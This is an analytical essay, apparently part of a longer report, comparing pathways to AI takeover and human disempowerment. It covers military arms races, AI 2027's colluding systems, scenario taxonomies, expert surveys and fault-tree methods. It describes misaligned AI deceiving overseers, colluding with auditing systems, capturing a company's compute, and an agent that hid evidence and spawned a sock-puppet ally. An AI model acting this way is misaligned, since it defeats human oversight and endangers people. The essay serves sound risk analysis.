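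That calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but a single development could make all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a long arms race in military AI. In an arms race each of the five conditions has an 80 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 40 per cent chance. The average chance of each condition is still 48 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4). But the chance that all five hold is now

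0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 7.4 per cent,

about three times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the arms race. An arms race could speed up procurement, put general AI models into weapons, justify new factories and make leaders reluctant to switch anything off. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether competition would push armies into relying on AI.

### Would rivalry make armies depend on AI?

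Cotra expects that every country's military would eventually become wholly dependent on AI to protect it from the AI-run militaries of other countries. For example, if one side's drones fire as soon as they detect a target and the other side's wait for a person to approve each shot, the second side will lose many of its drones while they wait. That gives the second side a reason to remove the approval step, even if neither government wants machines to make the decision. Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which war becomes too fast and complex for people to keep up.

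Steckler thinks it is wrong to assume that rivalry would suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI. He cites a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026), as a summary of the takeover scenarios he disputes. But his evidence about horses and floppy disks concerns equipment, and software can spread much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform gained 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42 per cent of the defence workforce, and that they had created 100,000 AI agents on it.

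Many of those users presumably wanted help with documents, which is far from giving AI control of an army. Using AI to help choose what to bomb is much closer. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to analyse intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. In the first 24 hours, US commanders used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

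At a thousand targets a day, one officer working round the clock would have had 86 seconds to check each target. Twenty officers sharing the work round the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each, which might be enough to look at the evidence properly. Whether people stay in charge of the same software or merely approve its choices can therefore depend on how many of them check its work. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that targeting may already be getting too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

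In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it steerable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI operates within the chain of command. Such rules could slow a handover of control to AI, but they would be hardest to uphold in a war that the country was losing.

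### When opposing armies' AI cooperates

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how this dependence could end in a takeover. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system that performs brilliantly on every test but is misaligned. The US government, which is racing China, deploys the system throughout the military and among policymakers. The system cites the race to argue for even wider deployment, which most officials already want. The few who object lose their credibility. Before long the government relies on the system so much that it is very unlikely to shut it down.

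The United States then has the system quickly build up industry and manufacture robots, and China does much the same with its own AI. In 2029 the two countries negotiate a peace agreement with the help of their AI systems. The systems secretly make their own deal, which produces a joint successor, Consensus-1, that inherits the misaligned goals of both. The robot economy keeps growing until people are in its way. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

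In this scenario, governments supply AI systems with factories, robots and access because they fear each other, so most of the obstacles to a hostile takeover never arise and no army loses a battle to AI. The scenario depends on Steckler's condition that people are careless enough to hand over the power.

Cotra argues that the opposing systems might cooperate. Developers would probably train them in broadly similar ways, so both could turn out to be misaligned. They could cooperate even if they had different goals. Suppose each system has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy half of what they are fighting over. Each can expect a quarter of the original total from fighting, but half from a deal to push people aside and share the world equally.

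The deal only works if each system can trust the other to keep it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, tells a story in which two systems fight instead. An American system persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop China's AI, and it takes control of all US defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese system decides that the American one is a threat and attacks. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which sends humanity back to the seventeenth century but leaves neither system to dominate it.

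These stories compress decades of military change into a few years. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, explains that 2027 was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI but not its median forecast. The team thinks events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, and that how fast AI improves matters more than the starting date. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, governments will have time to notice how dependent on AI their armies have become. If it takes one year, most of Steckler's bottlenecks will still be in place, unless the AI helps remove them.

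### Paths that need no fight

The takeover in *AI 2027* begins with deception, but people could also hand over authority without being deceived. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are currently too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but worries about what people will do to make them reliable. Most ways to do so involve rebuilding human work around AI. An army that rebuilt its headquarters around planning software could not easily go back, even if the software had never disobeyed an order.

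For the same reason, gradual disempowerment needs no battle, and neither does a takeover by a head of government whom the army already obeys or by a company whose AI already runs the armed forces. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that if companies do manage to align superintelligence, a tiny group, or even one person, will command the world's only army of superintelligent systems for some months.

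Armies still matter later on paths where nobody has to defeat one to gain power. Domination has to last, and people who have lost their influence might try to take it back. Human soldiers might refuse to stop them, but an automated army would not. Slow military adoption of AI may therefore protect people on these paths too, by keeping their loss of influence reversible for longer.

### What to look for

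The two sides expect different things to happen inside armed forces, and some of the differences are observable.

| What to observe | Would support Steckler | Would support Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to use force | People approve each strike and often reject the software's choice | Weapons fire unless someone intervenes in time |
| Exercises with AI switched off | Units still fight well | Units fail, or armies stop holding such exercises |
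| Software in weapons | Separate, narrow programs | One or two general models that link intelligence, planning and weapons |
| Launching and repairing drones | Crews do it by hand | Other machines do it |
| Time needed to replace older weapons | Decades | A few years |

How often people reject the software's recommendations would be especially informative. If officers approve 99.9 per cent of recommended targets, either the software is excellent or they have stopped checking. Armies could find out which by slipping in some obviously wrong targets, such as a hospital, and counting how many the officers catch.

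ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is enough to cancel an obvious mistake but not to examine the evidence. If armies said that even five seconds was too long, that would strongly suggest that competition was pushing people out of the decision.

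The evidence so far is mixed. AI has spread rapidly through offices and target planning, as Cotra's argument would predict, but people still launch and fly most of the drones. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, has called autonomous weapons an essential part of everything the military will do, and has also pointed out its growing dependence on private developers (Security Boulevard, *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). A former head of the CIA expects "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" to begin to appear by 2030 (TechSpot, *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030*, 2026). If soldiers are still loading drones onto catapults by then, Steckler's view of military change will look much stronger.

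Steckler worries that talk of a takeover will lead defence officials to dismiss the whole subject. He would rather focus on the damage that poorly controlled AI could already do in military settings, because many of the precautions against it would also make a takeover harder. For example, an army that regularly practises fighting without its AI is better prepared for a software failure, an enemy hacker and a misaligned model.

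## What distinguishes one path from another?

Choosing safeguards requires knowing how the paths differ. An army that can still fight without its AI is safer on several paths, but most safeguards are less versatile. Searching models for hidden goals would not stop a minister from closing colleges, and giving every citizen a share of the country's capital would not stop rogue agents.

### Speed, number and goals

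In 2021 two researchers compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover and concluded that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The variables are whether AI's abilities jump suddenly or improve step by step, whether one system takes over or many do, and which misaligned goals the systems pursue.

Goals can go wrong in two ways. The agent that put a bucket over its head had a badly chosen training objective, which researchers call *outer misalignment*. The agent that ignored the coin after researchers moved it had a reasonable objective but learned the wrong goal from it, which is *inner misalignment*.

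| Scenario | Speed | Systems | What is wrong with the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Either kind of misalignment |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer: maximise production |
| Christiano's first scenario | Gradual | Many | Outer: improve easily measured figures |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer: make the world look good to people |
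| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer: maximise production |
| Christiano's second scenario | Gradual | Many | Inner: for example, avoid being shut down |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One | Either kind of misalignment |

*Brain in a box* is the older account, in which one system becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's. In Critch's *Flash economy*, several systems become superintelligent within months, and each runs an industry. People enjoy free housing and food for a year, but by the second year they cannot stop the systems, which eventually use up the farmland and water.

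In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano, AI systems try to satisfy human judges. People keep correcting them when they cheat, until the systems find it easier to control the cameras and reports than to improve the world. In the second scenario of *What failure looks like*, systems that want influence behave well while they are weak. They take control during a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, when automated systems start failing one after another. *Soft takeoff*, by Kokotajlo, begins with many systems, but one of them buys more computers, improves itself and pulls ahead of the rest.

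The AI systems' goals affect when the point of no return comes. A training objective is like a set of cameras and gauges that developers use to judge the world. If the set is large, as in Christiano's first scenario, AI can't ruin much without a gauge showing it. The 2021 comparison gave perhaps even odds that AI would leave some people alone in that case. The Production Web's gauges record little except output, so drinking water could run out without lowering the score. Systems that simply seek influence don't have to keep any gauge looking good, so they can act as soon as they can stop people from taking back control. Other things being equal, the point of no return should come earliest in that scenario.

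Sudden and gradual takeovers depend on different assumptions. A sudden takeover requires AI to gain enormous ability very quickly, but it doesn't require people to make many mistakes. A gradual one requires less ability, but people would have to keep using dangerous systems for years, usually explained as a result of competition. Evidence that AI research is hard to accelerate therefore counts mainly against a sudden takeover, while evidence that companies and governments withdraw faulty systems counts mainly against a gradual one.

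### What the three variables miss

All seven scenarios assume misaligned AI that is highly agentic and broadly capable. In this comparison, a takeover is a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. The comparison excludes a president who uses obedient drones to abolish elections, a slow loss of human influence to AI that does its job correctly (if that can happen), and a takeover by a system with only a few decisive skills.

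The agents that attacked Hugging Face show another gap. There were many of them, and they apparently wanted a high score, which suggests a badly chosen objective. That description leaves out that they were running on the computers of a company that trains new models, which made them especially worrying. Where AI systems are running when they start to misbehave can matter as much as how many there are.

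*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes risks along seven dimensions, two of which add the most to this comparison. *Intent* separates deliberate misuse from accidents, and *entity* records whether people, AI or both cause the harm. People deliberately cause a coup that uses obedient AI, so on these dimensions it is closer to a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon than to an AI takeover, even if the coup and the takeover look alike. The paper itself mentions surveillance by authoritarian regimes as the same type of risk as biological weapons.

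A third dimension is *linearity*. The paper classifies sudden loss of control as linear, because one system carries out a plan step by step, and gradual loss of control as non-linear, because many systems affect one another and small failures compound. Blocking one essential step stops a linear plan, but in a non-linear process the pressure may return in another form, as when a payment that protects citizens' incomes makes them depend on the state. The paper therefore places most safeguards against sudden loss of control early, by halting development when AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research.

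The other dimensions help less. *Polarity* is whether there is one system or many, and *competency* is whether AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do. *Order* separates direct effects from knock-on effects, and *reach* is whether harm spreads beyond those involved. The paper gives sudden and gradual loss of control the same order and reach, so neither dimension distinguishes them. It also classifies the reach of both as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which is odd because loss of control might kill everyone.

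Its historical comparisons are more helpful. It compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. The president's coalition had increased its share of the vote six months earlier, but that support did not protect him once the armed forces turned against him. The paper compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares within minutes. Traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms before the crash. Share prices recovered within half an hour, so the crash is a good example of a slow build-up to sudden failure, but not of permanent loss.

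### Five paths side by side

The table below describes the plainest version of each path.

| Path | Who holds power at the end | Misaligned AI needed? | Force needed? | Likely warning | Point of no return | Safeguard that would block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | That system | Yes | Probably, or a credible threat | AI research speeds up sharply | Its lead becomes decisive | A halt before AI can improve itself rapidly |
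| Many ordinary systems | The systems together | Yes | Probably | Agents collude or copy themselves | They have servers that people cannot shut down | Systems that report one another, and control of the hardware |
| Capture of a company | Agents inside the company | Yes | Not at first | Unexplained computer use, altered records | They control the training of later models | Records that agents cannot alter, and approval of every large launch |
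| Gradual handover | Many AI systems, or a few owners | Disputed | No | Staff cannot take work back | Unclear | Binding limits on delegation, and regular practice without AI |
| Small group of people | The group | No | Sometimes | Leaders keep the best AI for themselves | They no longer need other people's cooperation | Control divided among several bodies |

How much force an AI needs depends on how much people have already handed over to AI. A brain in a box starts with almost nothing, so it needs weapons or technology far beyond anyone else's. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI already runs factories and drones when it turns on people, so it would need much less ability. Christiano's first scenario requires no ability to overpower anyone. Steckler's doubts about AI defeating armies are therefore strongest against the brain in a box and get weaker as AI takes over more of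 the economy.

The warnings are more disputed. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI system that runs a factory colludes with the system that audits it, and the factory reports excellent results without earning any money. Discovering this would warn people. But both systems might foresee being caught and wait until they are stronger, so the early scandals would never occur. People might also fix each scandal with a better sensor, conclude that the method works, and give the next generation of systems more responsibility. Small disasters could even damage the institutions that would have to respond.

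Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November about a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during an evaluation by AISI. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that when the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request. An agent that creates a false ally would be useful on the paths through a single system, a crowd of systems or a captured company. The incident therefore makes all three somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show which is most likely, and it is almost no evidence about whether a president would misuse AI.

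A warning also has to lead to action. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as the event in the survey question because the models had already been released, but it suggests that governments can act quickly. It remains unclear whether they would act against a system their own army relied on.

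It is also hard to say when a lead becomes decisive. A project might need a large share of the world's computing power or wealth before it could defeat everyone else, or it might need much less. Hitler's rise is some evidence that less can be enough. In 1920 he had a negligible share of the world's resources, but about twenty years later he started a war that killed tens of millions of people. However, he never came close to ruling the world, and he rose by persuading millions of people to follow him, so his career is better evidence that a weak actor can cause a catastrophe than that one can dominate humanity.

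Faster AI progress would make a lead more valuable, unless it also made secrets easier to steal. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. Theft on that scale would make it harder for one company's system to stay ahead of all the others.

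The same problem weakens the safeguard listed for the single system. If a company halted its work for safety reasons, a rival country that had already stolen its methods could carry on. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view. Successful alignment would block the paths through a single system, many systems or a captured company without requiring a halt. But in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

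Sources disagree even about who would hold power after a gradual handover, since the critic of Kulveit and his colleagues expects a few owners to keep it if AI is aligned. If the critic is right, the aligned version of this path ends as a coup would, with a few people in power. How they got there would still matter for prevention, because police can arrest people who plot a coup but would have nobody to arrest if the economy no longer needed most people's work.

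### How researchers have divided the probability

In August 2020 researchers sent a survey to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to divide the probability among several explanations.

| Explanation | Average share |
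|---|---|
| A single superintelligence | 16% |
| Christiano's first scenario (easily measured goals) | 18% |
| Christiano's second scenario (influence-seeking systems) | 16% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The three takeover scenarios together received about half the total, in roughly equal shares, but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one person, and 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the options. Answers were on average between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the option, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

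These averages assume that a catastrophe happens, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and accepted the averages would give the single superintelligence scenario a 1.6 per cent chance. The survey also had no separate option for a small group seizing power. Respondents could have counted that as misuse, as something else, or as no existential catastrophe if they thought humanity might flourish under such rulers.

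Newer surveys give more weight to power concentration, but their questions differ. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a small summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95. Forty-three of them wanted their field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who didn't expect AI to be able to do most jobs until after 2032.

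Their answers about effort don't show how likely they think each path is. A person can think a misaligned takeover is more likely and still want the next researcher to work on coups because so few people do. One critic also noted that the summit's reading list included essays in favour of giving coups more attention. An organiser replied that attendees had upvoted many of those essays, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organisers had invited leaders in existential risk, most of whom probably wouldn't have chosen that work if they thought the danger was remote.

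Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a wider group of 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average estimate was 18 per cent for the centralisation of power and about 17 per cent for misalignment. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 11 and 9 per cent, reductions of about two-fifths and nearly half.

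That is closer to a comparison of paths, but catastrophic harm is very different from domination. It could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without any loss of control. The definition of centralised power also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking more of inequality than of dictators. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one of them was to lead to catastrophe.

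The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about two outcomes that roughly correspond to an AI takeover and to concentrated power. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, compared with 2 per cent if progress is slow. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. These forecasts don't show which path is more likely, because countries can recover from authoritarian rule and a takeover could leave nearly everyone alive.

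### Christiano's three years

Christiano began his Toronto lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, and told the audience that nothing else he would say mattered more. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems with goals of their own would be in control, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow development down.

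A few days later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed. Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent a year would give 27 per cent over three years (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), and 50 per cent over three years would mean about 21 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21). The two statements are compatible because the 50 per cent figure assumes full speed and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year. But a headline that gave either number without its period and condition would mislead people.

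Christiano's definition includes takeovers by one system or many, from inside or outside a company, and excludes a dictator with obedient AI. His reasons for concern are narrower, since in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he mainly fears that AI will soon automate AI research and that the resulting systems will improve very quickly. He also told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. His forecast is therefore mostly about the fast paths, and someone who expected slow progress could reject it and still worry about gradual disempowerment.

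Christiano also said that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident, a remark that Gibbs (2026) put in the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. That claim concerns deaths over the rest of their lives, so it is separate from the three-year forecast. The probabilities of takeover and death can differ widely. In the online discussion of the February survey, one participant put AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly agreed with an estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies roughly a 9 per cent chance of extinction following such a takeover.

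| Source | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI takeover | One year | Developers may take some precautions | About 10% |
| Wells | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from centralised power | To 2030 | No new precautions | 18% (average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | To 2030 | Rapid progress | 1% (median) |
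| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | To 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% (median) |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | None | 25% (median) |

Matching the questions removes some of the disagreement, but much remains. If half of all takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity, Christiano's even odds of a takeover would mean a 25 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by late 2029, compared with the panel's 1 per cent by 2030. Both estimates assume very fast progress, so differences in wording can't explain most of that gap. Timing might explain some of it. The panel answered by 10 June, before agents attacked Hugging Face, and Christiano told his audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming.

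Even people who agree on the wording may interpret it differently. In the February survey, one respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another left out futures in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor that shares many of its values. The 23 per cent estimate for control by fewer than 25 people doesn't belong in the table because it assumes that alignment succeeds.

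A better survey would ask the same people about all five paths, with one definition of domination, one end date and no assumption about how fast AI improves. It would also ask how likely any two of the paths are to both occur.

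## What is the minimal path, and how is it identified?

A *minimal path* is a path that would no longer lead to domination if any one of its conditions were missing. Removing the conditions that a path doesn't need leaves a minimal path. This makes it easier to find conditions that two paths share, and a safeguard that removes a shared condition blocks both.

Writers on AI risk do not seem to have agreed on a meaning for the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, comes closest when it describes an engineering method for finding "critical failure pathways". People who look for the simplest or easiest route to an AI catastrophe could mean at least four different things:

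- *Fewest premises*: a reader has to accept as few claims as possible to believe in the path.
- *Lowest capability*: the path would work with the least capable AI.
- *Least departure from current practice*: the path requires the smallest change in what companies and governments already do.
- *No removable condition*: the path would fail without any one of its conditions.

Suppose a prisoner could escape in two ways. He could bribe the guard who carries the keys, or he could loosen a bar and climb the wall while the searchlight was off. Bribery has fewer conditions, but if the guards are honest and the searchlight breaks down every week, climbing requires less change in how the prison already runs. Both routes are minimal in the sense that neither has a condition that could be removed, even though climbing has more conditions.

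Cotra's argument about the easiest path to transformative AI is about departures from current practice, because it starts with developers who train models in the simplest way. What counts as a departure changes over time. Running a thousand agents at once would have been unusual in 2022, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands for a single test in July 2026.

The most useful definition of a minimal path for choosing safeguards is one that would fail if any of its conditions were removed, so preventing any one condition blocks it. People more often identify the minimal path by counting premises, which can mislead.

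### Two premises, four or six

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the case for catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 into six premises. It gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
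| AI that would seek power in unintended ways, but looks attractive to use, is much easier to build than AI that would not | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the figure unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps his other figures, would get 9.9 per cent.

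Dung's argument, which runs to 2100, has four substantive premises:

1. Humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, it will.
3. If it does, some of that AI will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

A fifth premise, that such an attempt would succeed, is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

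That definition makes Dung's argument look shorter than it is. Carlsmith gives a 60 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would cause enormous damage and still fail to disempower humanity. In Dung's version, the same doubt belongs in the first premise. Someone like Steckler, who thinks armies would be very hard to overcome, would have to reject that premise's claim that people can build "capable" AI, even if he expected extremely clever AI. Dung also doesn't need Carlsmith's last premise, because his conclusion is disempowerment, whether or not it is a catastrophe.

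Dropping a premise is different from merging it with another. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Removing a premise from an argument cannot lower the probability that all its premises are true. Carlsmith's argument gives 5.1 per cent with its last premise, that the outcome would be a catastrophe, and 5.4 per cent without it. The second figure is more relevant to domination, which does not have to be a catastrophe.

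Merging premises doesn't reduce the number of things that have to be true. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gets an overall probability of about 5 per cent. The premise he puts at 20 per cent combines three of the original premises and covers every step from dangerous AI to existential catastrophe. A reader who saw only the short version might not notice how much has to happen between the two.

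Long lists of premises can make a conclusion seem too unlikely, because people are often reluctant to call anything more than 90 per cent likely. Someone who never goes above that figure can give a six-premise argument at most a 53 per cent chance, and a twenty-premise version of the same argument at most 12 per cent. Carlsmith warns about both effects. He also notes that his total is a lower bound, because catastrophe could occur even if a premise were false. For example, researchers might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

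The number of premises depends largely on how a writer arranges them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as four claims, but the first contains four smaller claims about when AI will arrive and what it will be like. The claim about misalignment includes two possible causes, a badly specified goal and a goal the system learned wrongly. Either would be enough for misalignment, so adding the second cause makes the claim more likely, whereas adding another requirement would make it less likely.

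*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* argues for concern about AI without assuming that AI will have goals or act as an agent, or that progress will be fast or slow. Its argument relies on the power that people will gain by developing AI and on the history of sudden increases in human power. Making fewer assumptions leaves the argument harder to reject, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. It gives a reason to take AI seriously, but an account of a path to domination also has to explain who ends up in control and why nobody can reverse it.

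### What fault trees add

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the events that could cause it. American regulators require fault trees for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022), in *BFL*, use a small tree about Covid-19 on a building site. The virus can be present for either of two reasons:

- An infected worker joins the team AND nobody detects the infection.
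- The team uses an infected object AND disinfection fails.

A *cut set* is any set of events that is enough to cause the failure. All four events together are a cut set, but two of them are unnecessary. A *minimal cut set* has no unnecessary events. The two minimal cut sets in this tree are the infected worker with the failed detection, and the infected object with the failed disinfection.

Engineers can find minimal cut sets by writing out every combination of events that would cause the failure, then deleting any that contains a smaller one. For example, they would delete "an infected worker joins, nobody detects it, and it is raining", because the first two events are enough to cause the failure. Some trees have voting gates, which require a certain number of events out of a larger group. If a coup needed machines from any two of an army's three suppliers, the tree would have three minimal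 cut sets, one for each pair.

A *minimal path set* is a smallest set of events whose prevention guarantees safety. To break both routes, the builders must prevent one event from each, which gives four minimal path sets. For example, they could keep out infected workers and disinfect objects properly. The name is confusing here because an engineer's path set leads to safety, whereas a minimal path to domination corresponds to a minimal *cut* set.

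The guarantee holds only if the tree includes every way the outcome can happen. If a visitor could also bring in the virus and the tree leaves this out, all four sets of precautions may fail. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, an additional failure can never prevent the outcome. Representing a coup that might prevent a later AI takeover would require a NOT gate, which specifies that an event must *not* occur.

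The removal test can also give a trivial answer. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone. That is in effect domination, so all the other premises can be removed, leaving a path with one condition that doesn't explain how domination comes about. To be useful, the conditions have to describe what leads to domination without including domination itself.

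### Layers that could each save humanity

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity could survive AI. They begin with only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways one of these premises could be false. Building such AI might be too difficult, or people might ban it. If people did build it, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had such a reason.

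Any one of the four protections would be enough for survival, so each is a minimal path set with a single member. Destruction has one minimal cut set, in which all four protections fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of destruction is about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues add that negating any of Dung's premises also produces a survival story.

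But not all of their protections would prevent domination. Their definition of survival includes a future in which AI controls the world's government but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under the definition of domination used here, that future would qualify if people could never reverse it. So a well-meaning AI ruler could fit their alignment story and still dominate humanity. The minimal path therefore depends on which outcome is being considered.

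One protection could be enough even if humanity has to avoid several pathways, because a single protection may block more than one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides futures in which AI kills all or almost all people into five pathways. In four of them, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. Humanity survives only if it avoids all five, but a ban that kept AI too weak to kill everyone would block them all.

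The five pathways cover every possible case, since someone either intends the killing or doesn't. But they are not minimal paths, because we can know that a state intends to kill everyone without knowing what else it would need to succeed.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the older account of AI risk, in which AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. A catastrophe occurs in their model if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and then acts unsafely. Six conditions must hold together:

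1. AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a *seed AI*, a first system that is able to do this.
3. Containment fails. Containment means anything that stops AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, such as software restrictions, enhanced human abilities or other AI systems that police it.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe, as some writers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would.
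6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The removal test suggests that this list could be shorter. If people have built a seed AI that can become superintelligent, superintelligence must be possible, so condition 1 adds nothing to condition 2. Condition 6 may also be unnecessary. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, condition 6 holds whenever the others do. Listing such conditions can still be helpful, because people may want to estimate them separately.

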